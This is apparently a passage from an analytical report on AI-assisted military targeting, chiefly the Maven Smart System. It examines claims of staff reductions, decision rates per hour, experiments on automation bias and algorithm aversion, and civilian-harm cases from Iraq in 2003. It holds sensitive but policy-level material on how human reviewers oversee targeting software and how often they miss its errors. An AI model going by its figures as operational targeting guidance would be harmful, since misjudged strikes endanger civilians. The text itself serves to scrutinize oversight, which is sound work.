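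The corps connected Space Force operations to MSS in February 2023, and NATO members joined an exercise that year. The exercise series was still running in December 2025, when troops and companies met at Fort Bragg to test drones and defenses against small drones while sharing targeting data through MSS, according to *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (2025).

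The corps ran these exercises to improve its software, not to measure how many people a war would need.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The two cases behind the 20-versus-2,000 comparison differ in almost every respect that affects staffing. To measure how much labor MSS saves, the Army would have to give the same job to one cell with MSS and one without it.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Scarlet Dragon |
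|---|---|---|
| Scope | A month of air war across a whole country | One corps practicing strikes, mainly with artillery |
| Support staff | The 2,000 may include the entire air operations center | The 20 are only the members of the cell |
| Targets | Often mobile or fleeting | Practice targets, some of them simulated |
| Error rate | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Opposition | Iraqi forces firing missiles and guns | None at the practice targets |

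Some of the reduction in staff may come from the choice of weapon. A rocket doesn't need a tanker, an escort or a rescue helicopter, so an artillery cell can be smaller than an air headquarters even with identical software. But artillery in a war still needs help from people outside the cell. In 2003 the air operations center had to clear airspace 414 times for ATACMS, a long-range Army missile, so that the missiles wouldn't hit friendly aircraft. On a training range, somebody can close the airspace in advance.

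The corps also had outside help from company engineers and from the ground crews and mission planners who supported the F-35s in the 2021 exercise. A fair count would include such people in both cases or in neither.

The type of target affects staffing too. The cell in Iraq handled time-sensitive targets, so people had to be on watch even when nothing was happening. Many pre-invasion targets are buildings and other fixed sites that staff can study for weeks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the corps's success as one in "deliberate targeting", the slower kind, but the 2024 study compares the corps with a cell for time-critical targets. A cell that handles 50 known buildings in a day has not necessarily matched one that finds and hits five moving launchers.

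An exercise also doesn't have to run around the clock for a month. If 20 people split into two 12-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at a time, with nobody to replace those who fell ill. To keep 20 people at their desks day and night, the corps would need at least 40.

These figures are hard to interpret without an error rate, because a cell can always go faster by accepting more wrong targets. Moseley's statistics on time-sensitive strikes give the number of missions flown, but not how many hit what the cell thought it was hitting. The 2024 study gives no error rate for the corps's cell, although exercises are the best place to measure one. The organizers know what every object on the range is, so they could count the real targets the cell missed and the harmless objects it accepted.

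The enemy created much of the work in 2003. Coalition crews reported 1,660 launches of surface-to-air missiles and rockets, and enemy fire brought down seven manned aircraft. Planners had to arrange escorts, jamming and rescue because of that threat. An enemy also hides its equipment and puts out decoys. Finding the inflatable tank at Fort Bragg counted as a success for the algorithm, but in a war an inflatable tank is usually a decoy, and hitting one wastes a missile.

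Training and practice may also explain some of the corps's advantage. Only about 43 percent of the people in the 2003 center had received formal training for work in an air operations center, and its staff had nearly tripled for the war. A smaller group of trained people might have managed the same work without new software. The corps, by contrast, had practiced with MSS in one exercise after another.

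### The productivity claim that survives

The corps still made substantial gains for an artillery headquarters. A cell of about 20 people using MSS could take targets from detection to a fire order in exercises, and researchers with access to the corps's data judged its performance equal to that of the best-known cell of 2003. The cell also passed target data to the firing unit far faster than before.

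MSS probably reduced the need for outside help too. According to Probasco, the Army staffs that coordinate artillery and other strikes lack easy access to commercial and military satellite data without it. An officer who can open an image directly doesn't have to ask another headquarters for it, which saves both of them work. So the software may replace some of the support that the 2003 cell got from the rest of the center, though not the center itself.

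The hundredfold reduction is much harder to defend. If the 20 people in the corps's cell relied on another 180 analysts, engineers and planners during an exercise, counting them would reduce the ratio from 100 to ten. The comparison would still favor the cell, because the exercise was easier than the war.

O'Callaghan, now retired, said on a podcast that a classified study had found that staff using Maven could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, a summary of The Economist's reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. He added that the system had improved since. Planning a whole operation is a bigger job than running a targeting cell, so his figure doesn't directly contradict the hundredfold one, and outsiders can't check a classified study. But he led the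 development of MSS at the corps and had every reason to make its results sound impressive, so if he puts the saving at a factor of ten for a task of that size, a commander shouldn't plan on a factor of 100.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing who was included in the 2,000 and the 20, how long each group worked and what "performance" meant, without revealing anything about a real target. Better still, the corps could run the same exercise twice with equally trained staff, once with MSS and once without, and count everyone who helped.

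## How much time each targeting decision gets

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly how many people the cell of 20 replaced, but the time 20 people would have for each target can be calculated for a given rate. The usual starting point is the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts to one every 3.6 seconds.

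At 1,000 decisions an hour, 3.6 seconds is the average gap between one decision and the next, not the time spent on each. Similarly, a factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes longer to build, because many are on the line at once. One person making all 1,000 decisions in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, while twenty people sharing them equally would have 72 seconds for each.

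Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that gives people a risk score, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike.

### What the published rates count

The Army's goal first appeared in 2024, when Probasco described it as a hope of Army leaders for their "firing units". Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, repeated it almost word for word. Neither explains whether the 1,000 decisions an hour apply to each unit or to several together. If ten units shared them, and each had a cell of 20, each decision could get 12 minutes of one person's time. Neither explains how long a unit would have to keep up the pace, which would mean 24,000 decisions over a full day.

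An officer told Manson in 2024 that Maven had raised the maximum number of targets he could sign off himself from 30 an hour to 80. At the new rate he had at most 45 seconds for each target, down from 120. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has since described an artillery targeter, apparently the same man, who began as a skeptic and had little idea why the software flagged each target.

He may not have lost any time to think, however. That depends on how much of the 120 seconds he used to spend fetching data, which we can't tell from the two rates alone. If the software now does all the fetching and he used to spend more than 75 seconds on it, he has more time for judgment than before. If he used to spend only 30 seconds on it, his thinking time has fallen by half, from 90 seconds to 45.

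U.S. Air Force statistics for 2003 list 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which the command defined narrowly as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. They list another 686 against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important. That makes 842 missions in 720 hours, or roughly 1.2 an hour, one every 51 minutes. The Army's goal is more than 800 times as high, but the Air Force figures include only decisions that sent aircraft toward a target. The cell must also have considered targets and dropped them.

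By the same document's figures, the rate in 2003 was either about one an hour or more than 40, depending on what one counts. Over the month, commands nominated 30,542 aim points, the exact spots where weapons should hit, or about 42 an hour. The prioritized list had 25,240, and forces struck 19,898. In most of those strikes, aircrews were searching an assigned area or supporting ground troops, so headquarters probably didn't choose each aim point.

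The XVIII Airborne Corps has also used Maven in a real war. In 2022 it passed "points of interest" to Ukraine, a term meant to avoid suggesting that the United States was choosing targets in a war with Russia. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The busiest day averaged about 11 an hour, and the Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire. At the Army's goal, a unit would get through 267 in 16 minutes.

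In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS, which would put the old limit at roughly 100 a day. That limit is hard to reconcile with 2003, when forces struck an average of about 660 aim points a day. But one target can have several aim points, and the average falls to about 140 without the strikes by aircrews searching for targets and those supporting ground troops. The increase may be tenfold, but that depends on what counts as a target and who chose it.

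The pace in Iran also fell. Manson told Bateman that the total had reached about 6,000 after ten days, and Stanley later put it at 13,000 after 38 days. The daily average dropped from 1,000 on the first day to about 560 over the next nine, and then to about 250. One likely reason is that planners had chosen many of the early targets before the war. Manson pointed out that others may have been dynamic targets, found during the fighting. The public totals don't separate the two kinds, although an officer might have had weeks to review a target chosen before the war and minutes to review a dynamic one.

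The highest daily figure is 5,000 targets. According to GZERO Media, Manson says that MSS could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. This fits a remark that CSIS cites from her book, in which an anonymous NGA official says language models made targeting five times faster. The 5,000 figure describes how many targets the system can handle, and even in the first ten days in Iran, US forces struck an average of only 600 a day.

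| Figure | What it counts | Rate per hour | Time for each if one person decided them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Missions against time-sensitive and dynamic targets | 1.2 | 51 minutes |
| Ukraine, record day in 2022 | Points of interest passed on | 11 | 5.4 minutes |
| Iran, 38 days | Targets struck | 14 | 4.2 minutes |
| One officer without Maven | Targets signed off | 30 | 2 minutes |
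| Iran, first 24 hours | Targets struck | 42 | 86 seconds |
| One officer with Maven | Targets signed off | 80 | 45 seconds |
| MSS with language models | Targets "processed" | 208 | 17 seconds |
| US Army goal | Targets chosen or dismissed | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |

The last column is useful for comparing rates, but it does not estimate how long anyone took. If a single desk had approved all of the first day's strikes in Iran, it would have had 86 seconds for each, almost twice as long as Manson's officer had with Maven. But the work was probably spread over many desks and several weeks.

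The Arms Control Association reported during the war that analysts worried officers had "ever-diminishing time" to review targets. Strike totals can't show whether they are right, because a command that doubles its targets and triples its reviewers has more time for each target. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. The speed figure Whitworth gave in his speech was for the software. He said the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80 percent in a year.

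### Sharing the work among reviewers

The number of people a given rate requires follows from a simple formula:

*reviewers = targets per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60*

A unit that reviews 1,000 targets an hour for five minutes each needs about 83 people working at once, more than four times the cell of 20. It needs about 167 to do this around the clock in 12-hour shifts.

The 72 seconds available to a cell of 20 is also an upper limit. It has to cover all the cell's work on a target, including the lawyer's advice and the collateral damage estimate, and it assumes that all 20 people review targets for the whole hour and do nothing else. If only five of them can approve targets, each target gets 18 seconds of an approver's time. If one commander makes every decision, the figure really is 3.6 seconds. Delegating approval therefore adds more time per decision than any likely improvement in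 the software.

Targets also arrive unevenly. Suppose 83 people take five minutes over each target, and half of the hour's 1,000 nominations arrive in the first ten minutes because a satellite has passed over. By then, the reviewers have dealt with about 167, and 333 are waiting. The last in line will wait another 20 minutes before anyone looks at it, and our radar truck may have left by then. To catch such targets, a cell needs either enough reviewers to handle the peaks, some of whom will be idle at other times, or permission to spend less time on each target when many arrive at once.

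Shortening the whole process is a different aim from handling more targets. In 2000 General John Jumper, who then led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted to destroy newly found targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity. More recently, Whitworth said that one unit's time from detecting a target to attacking it had dropped from hours to minutes in an exercise. A cell can shorten the process by removing waits between offices, without reducing the time people spend reviewing the target.

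The two aims interact. If each target takes nine minutes from start to finish and 1,000 arrive each hour, 150 are open at any moment. In a cell of 20, each person would be following seven or eight at once.

### Dismissing the easy cases first

Because the goal includes dismissals, the cell doesn't have to divide its time equally among targets. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are plainly wrong or unimportant, and reviewers dismiss each in five seconds. That takes 75 minutes of work. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes between them in an hour, so 1,125 minutes are left for the other 100 targets, or about 11 minutes each.

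Eleven minutes is enough to look at the video again, compare it with intercepted signals and phone someone. The main risk is now in the five-second dismissals. If reviewers get 2 percent of them wrong, they miss 18 real targets an hour, and one of those could be a missile launcher that is about to fire. The arrangement is still better for the driver of a water tanker, since the hasty decisions are dismissals, which can't hurt him, rather than approvals, which could kill him.

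The time available for each decision depends heavily on how many targets are easy to dismiss. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the software's precision on its own was 44 percent in a 2021 test that Colonel O'Callaghan described. Precision normally means the share of flagged objects that the software identified correctly. At that level, reviewers should dismiss 560 of every 1,000 nominations, and a cell of 20 would have about 2.6 minutes for each of the rest.

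More accurate software leaves less time to review each correct nomination, because fewer nominations can be quickly dismissed as wrong. If the software were right 90 percent of the time, only 100 nominations would be wrong, and the other 900 would get 79 seconds each. A commander could still dismiss many correct nominations because the targets weren't worth a missile, but that takes a judgment about the campaign as well as a glance at a picture. If each dismissal takes five seconds, 20 people can give a five-minute review to at most about 227 of the 1,000 targets, and only if they dismiss the other 773, whether or not those should be dismissed.

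Sorting also works only if reviewers feel free to dismiss doubtful targets. An officer who expects blame for every launcher that escapes will keep them under review, and each one leaves less time for the other targets.

Software does some sorting before a person sees anything. Whitworth said that his agency uses AI to sift "millions of detects" a day. Many must be repeat sightings of the same object, or things nobody would attack, but even 24,000 decisions a day would cover only about 1 percent of two million detections. The software and the people who set its thresholds handle nearly all the rest, and reviewers spend no time on the mistakes made there.

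### What the sums leave out

An approval can be quick because other people have already done the work. In O'Callaghan's 2021 test, analysts still needed about an hour after the software had shown them where to look. They no longer had to search 700 square kilometers of imagery, he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and their accuracy rose from about 85 percent to more than 95 percent. If an officer then approved one of their targets in 45 seconds, he would be relying on that hour of work, so the quick approval would be far less worrying than if he were the first person to look at the imagery.

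Several people may also handle the same target. At 1,000 targets an hour, the six human steps in the decision cycle that Manson described to Hendrix would create 6,000 tasks an hour, leaving each person in a cell of 20 with 12 seconds per task. If software did three of the six steps, each person would have 24 seconds. Automation can therefore give people more time for each remaining task, as its supporters say, if the number of targets stays the same. If the number of targets more than doubles, people have less time per task than before.

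Batch approval can make a careful decision look hasty. Manson told Bateman that early in the war in Ukraine, the corps trained Maven's algorithms on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Suppose an officer spends five minutes deciding to attack a similar column of 50 vehicles. If each vehicle is recorded as a separate decision, he has made 50 decisions at an average of six seconds each, and two officers working at this rate could beat the Army's goal. Five minutes may be plenty to decide that the column is hostile, but someone still has to check whether any of the vehicles is an ambulance.

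The supply of weapons limits how many targets a force can usefully approve. In 2003 the coalition used 29,199 bombs and missiles in a month, about three for every two aim points it struck, according to the U.S. Air Force. At the same ratio, a force that approved all 1,000 targets an hour, with one aim point each, would use that many weapons in less than 20 hours. At 100 an hour, it would take about eight days. Ammunition supply limits artillery in the same way, which is why Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want faster resupply.

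So the goal makes sense over a sustained period only if most of the decisions are to dismiss a target. A shortage of weapons is also a good reason to slow down. A cell with enough missiles for 50 strikes in the next hour gains little by approving a 51st target. Its 20 people could instead spend up to 24 minutes of combined work on each of the 50, minus the time needed to select those targets.

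## Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Twenty-four minutes per target is useful only if reviewers can tell a wrong nomination from a right one. They can fail through automation bias, such as accepting the label "radar" on a water tanker because the software supplied it, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a correct label because it came from software.

Critics of targeting software worry mostly about automation bias, but algorithm aversion can kill civilians too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing its passengers. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

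### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both errors. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Their clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they answered and then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or to a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

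In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could reliably check the AI's advice by eye. The researchers therefore measured the two errors only in the five easier rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. The researchers also estimated the rates for only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. In both groups, about 45 percent of the rounds counted as rejections of correct advice.

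The cadets' two rates differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is 20 out of 516 rounds, apparently all the easier rounds with AI advice. These include the rounds where the AI was right, about half the total, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The 8.3 percent excludes those rounds, so it is the better guide to what happens when the software makes a mistake.

However, the researchers counted cadets as following the AI's bad advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already made the same mistake had nothing to change, so was counted as rejecting the advice. The other 91.7 percent of the AI's mistakes may therefore include some that cadets had also made and didn't catch.

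The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well later, then in 100 rounds with wrong advice, 23 would have started with the same wrong answer as the AI. About eight more would have switched to it, leaving 69 correct answers. Civilians got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than chance, and the same calculation gives them 34 correct answers. Many of them may have followed the AI because they had no confidence in their own answer, which is reasonable.

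The 45 percent figure for algorithm aversion probably has the same problem, since it seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Suppose the AI was right in 258 of the 516 rounds. With 77 percent accuracy, the cadets would already have agreed with it in about 199 of those. The researchers counted 229 rejections, so only about 30 would have been real rejections. On these assumptions, cadets who started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's correction about half the time, while those who started with a right answer were misled only about a tenth of the time. That would be a fairly good result, and better than the published percentages suggest.

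Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" sources were wrong just as often as the others because the researchers had set the errors at random. Trusting a statement about testing is sensible only if the statement is true for the conditions the cadets are working in.

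The researchers think military education and lessons about AI may explain why the cadets did better, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

The West Point participants judged each aircraft before they saw any advice, but in a targeting cell the software has usually put a yellow box on the screen before the analyst looks at the truck.

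Reviewers probably catch more of the software's mistakes if they make their own judgment before seeing its answer. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people who compared faces with an AI's help did much worse when the AI was wrong. The researchers cite preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first and treat the AI as a second opinion. If so, the West Point experiment probably underestimates automation bias in a cell that works from the software's labels.

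Wrong suggestions can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent.

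Experience helped a lot, but the best group still got more than half of those cases wrong. Rating a mammogram takes finer judgment than telling a tank from a bus, so analysts looking at a clear picture should do better than the radiologists did. On a harder question, such as whose truck it is, analysts may perform more like the radiologists.

Telling people that the software can be wrong may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On images where the AI gave wrong advice, people without its help made errors 4 percent of the time. The rate was 35 percent for people with its help, or 32 percent if the researchers had warned them about possible errors. The warning seems to have helped more in a later phase, when the error rates on the same kind of image were 24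 percent without the warning and 15 percent with it.

Carelessness in these experiments could not hurt anyone. The face-matching researchers suggest that people may agree with an AI more readily when nothing depends on the answer. A targeteer has a much stronger reason to double-check, but less freedom to take the time to do so.

### Officers who distrust the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite problem. The experiment tested a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, there was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the software, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the software's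 reasoning reduced the aversion.

One researcher, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describes what appears to be the same work, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The researcher complains that people repeat the claim of automation bias in targeting so often that it could become conventional wisdom without evidence.

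The complaint is fair. This is the largest of the military experiments, and its results make it hard to believe that soldiers simply do whatever the software recommends. But soldiers can be reluctant to approve strikes without being good at spotting the wrong ones. For the same reason, an explanation that makes officers more willing to accept the software's advice is an improvement only if they don't also accept more of its errors.

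Surveys of trust have a similar limit. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, examined what shapes trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. An officer's survey answers could help a trainer, but the trainer can't use them to predict how many mislabeled tankers the officer would notice.

### Long searches and tired reviewers

The experiment that most resembles work in a targeting cell comes from the US Navy. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar images for particular objects. In most sessions, software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each one. Like the version the military uses, the software missed some targets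 and circled some harmless objects.

Each participant did four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep, starting at seven in the morning. A session could last up to three hours, and most lasted more than an hour. The West Point test, by comparison, took a median of 12 minutes.

Participants caught roughly three-quarters of the software's false alarms, accepting between 21 and 27 percent of the wrong circles they saw, depending on the session. They also rejected between 17 and 22 percent of the correct circles. When they were rested, the software made almost no difference to how many of the main targets they found, which was 79.4 percent with its help and 78.7 percent without it.

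Fatigue affected accuracy less than one might expect. By the last session, the average participant's alertness score had fallen well below the level at which the risk of human error becomes high, but participants still found 78.3 percent of the targets and accepted no more wrong circles than before. They also worked faster, taking about 73 minutes compared with 103 when rested. Their trust in the software fell, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The change in confidence would matter in a targeting cell, where a commander often has to rely on how sure an analyst sounds.

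The study can't show whether the software kept tired people from doing worse, because nobody did a late session without it. Participants may also have improved with practice, which would hide some of the effect of fatigue. And because the software's error rate is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its mistakes were common enough to keep people alert.

### Rare mistakes

That error rate matters because people check less when a machine is usually right. Summarizing decades of research, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that people get worse at noticing a signal the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it. Operators also check an automated system less when it fails less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

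The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time, and no army would field a detector that bad at such a simple task. An analyst who has just seen 50 correct boxes in a row is in a very different position from a cadet on the tenth picture, so the cadets' results don't show how that analyst would judge the next box.

Catching one mistake may not keep a reviewer alert for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Some of the agents' work contained defects that gave no visible sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They also found that people who missed a defect were often highly confident, and that seeing the results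 of earlier rounds did not correct this.

Checking everything with equal care may not work either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look for errors there. Targeteers could do the same if they knew, for example, that a detector confuses tankers with radar trucks in snow. But someone must first have measured those weaknesses, and reviewers could still miss errors caused by weaknesses nobody has found yet.

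### Alerts that never appear

All the wrong advice in the West Point study was visible to participants. Researchers call acting on bad advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only errors of commission.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes ordinary automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and picking the wrong one because the system recommended it. When the system omits the right target, the commander does not see it on the screen.

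Software can overlook a missile launcher, but its omissions can also harm civilians. If it searches the area around a truck and marks no school, the analyst may take the empty map as proof that there is no school. Smith and colleagues write that people tend to stop searching once they have found something, and may assume that the software has found everything. Both habits would make this problem worse. Their results combine targets that the software circled with targets that it missed, so they don't show how often its omissions misled people.

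### What the Air Force trials measured

The US Air Force has tested people and AI together in a series of trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In July 2025 the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. An algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that some of the algorithm's options would not have worked. For example, an option might call for an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

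Someone who knows the weapon would catch that mistake quickly, but someone told only that the option ranks highest might not. A more positive official account, the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. A commander needs only one good solution for each problem, so nobody would have to check them all, but somebody has to make sure that the chosen one is valid.

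In the next trial, in September 2025, people and AI tools made whole plans, such as how to carry out an airstrike or protect a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

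The comparison disadvantaged the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said the organizers deliberately put operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The company with the best tool had also carefully converted the briefing material into a form its software could use. But real wars are also stressful and unfamiliar, and 97 percent is an impressive result.

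If people facing an unfamiliar problem produce a valid plan only half the time, they may not be able to pick out the three bad plans in every hundred that the software produces. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but the trial compared how well people and software write plans, and did not test how well people review them.

Accounts of later trials also emphasize speed. In May 2026 Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time it once needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Henley (2026) reported in September that another trial had shown such teams could significantly speed up the kill chain. None of these accounts gives the share of the software's bad options that operators noticed.

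### Maven against the analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven, about 60 percent compared with 84 percent for analysts, date from 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven was trained mostly on images of deserts and did worse elsewhere. Developers have since had more than two years to improve it, and AI has advanced very quickly in that time, so these figures are a poor guide to how the system performs today.

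How much a reviewer adds depends on how often the reviewer and the software make the same mistakes. If the software is wrong 40 percent of the time and an analyst 16 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object only about 6 percent of the time. If the analyst simply accepts the software's label, the pair will be wrong 40 percent of the time, much worse than the analyst alone. Real pairs fall between these two rates, partly because the same clouds and camouflage fool both of them.

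In the 2021 test that Colonel O'Callaghan described, the analysts became more accurate with the software's help, so they must have rejected most of its mistakes. But they had about an hour, and because more than half of the flagged objects were wrong, they were unlikely to forget to look for mistakes.

### What a catch rate means for 1,000 nominations

Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the mistakes let five through, and those who catch half let 25 through. The table also includes the rates from three of the experiments. Those experiments used very different tasks, so the rates show only how wide the range is.

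| Reviewers | Share of mistakes caught | Wrong nominations approved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers (hypothetical) | 90 percent | 5 |
| Naval personnel in Smith and colleagues | 73 to 79 percent | 11 to 13 |
| West Point cadets, estimated from Kahn and colleagues | 69 percent | 16 |
| Less careful reviewers (hypothetical) | 50 percent | 25 |
| Very experienced radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion* | 45.5 percent | 27 |
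| Inexperienced radiologists in the same experiment | 19.8 percent | 40 |

Reviewers who catch the software's mistakes usually reject some correct nominations too. If they did so as often as the naval personnel did, they would dismiss between 165 and 206 of the 950 real targets.

Better software can make up for some loss of attention. If a detector is wrong 400 times in 1,000 and reviewers catch 90 percent of its mistakes, 40 get through. If another is wrong 50 times in 1,000, but its reliability makes reviewers so relaxed that they catch only half of its mistakes, 25 get through. Civilians near the targets would be safer with the second detector, and safer still if its reviewers stayed alert.

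The US Army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour. If 50 of those nominations were wrong, reviewers who caught 90 percent of the errors would approve 5 wrong targets an hour, and reviewers who caught half would approve 25. The two groups' total approvals would still be close, at 955 and 975, assuming neither rejected any real targets.

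## What wartime strikes show

In a war, outsiders see the strikes and sometimes learn who died, but they never see how many nominations a cell approved or rejected. Investigators and journalists have still learned a good deal about who reviewed certain strikes in Iraq, Somalia, Gaza and Iran, how long the reviewers had and what they knew. The software was rarely the only change, because governments often loosened the rules for strikes at about the same time.

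### Iraq, 2003: months for some targets, minutes for others

The invasion of Iraq shows how well a large staff did before Maven existed. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), based on a month of investigation in the country, concluded that planned air strikes had generally done little harm to civilians. Staff at Central Command had estimated the damage for every preplanned target, in many cases months before the war. They started with more than 11,000 aim points, dropped many and changed the plans for others, which left 24 to 28 targets where a strike would probably still kill many civilians. Officers briefed these up to President Bush, and US forces hit 20 of them.

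Strikes on Iraqi leaders went much worse. According to an extract in the ICRC's *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage*, a Defense Department source told the investigators that Central Command had not made adequate damage estimates for all the strikes because officers believed they had too little time. The investigators believed this haste contributed to excessive civilian casualties.

On April 7, for example, a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in the Mansur district of Baghdad, where US intelligence believed Saddam Hussein was holding a meeting. The strike came only 45 minutes after the intelligence and killed an estimated 18 civilians, but not Saddam. The location reportedly came from a satellite phone whose position was accurate only to within 100 meters, whereas half of such bombs should land within 13 meters of the aimpoint. A bigger staff could have estimated the damage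 around the house more carefully, but that would not have helped them determine whether it was the right house.

Two days earlier, an aircraft had bombed a house in Basra in an attempt to kill General Ali Hassan al-Majid. He survived, but 17 civilians died. In this case staff had made an estimate. Human Rights Watch thinks it allowed for a high level of civilian damage, which commanders may have accepted because they wanted al-Majid dead. If so, more time would not necessarily have changed the decision.

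The planned and hurried strikes differed in their targets as well as in the time available, so time may not fully explain their different results. The same headquarters handled both using the same damage-modeling software. But most of the planned targets were in places that civilians could not enter, whereas the hurried strikes were aimed at leaders thought to be in residential streets. Even an unhurried estimate for a house in Basra would have shown many people at risk.

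Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of time-sensitive targeting in the same air operations center allows a closer comparison, because American officers led some shifts and Royal Air Force officers led others. The Americans pressed ahead, while the British worked under stricter rules and rechecked the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace. No strike on the British-led shifts hit friendly forces or caused significant collateral damage.

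The cell had about 25 people and presumably used the same software whoever was in charge, so neither staffing nor software is likely to explain the difference between shifts. It is harder to separate the effect of the officers' caution from that of their stricter rules. The British-led shifts may also have approved fewer strikes or left the riskiest ones to the Americans.

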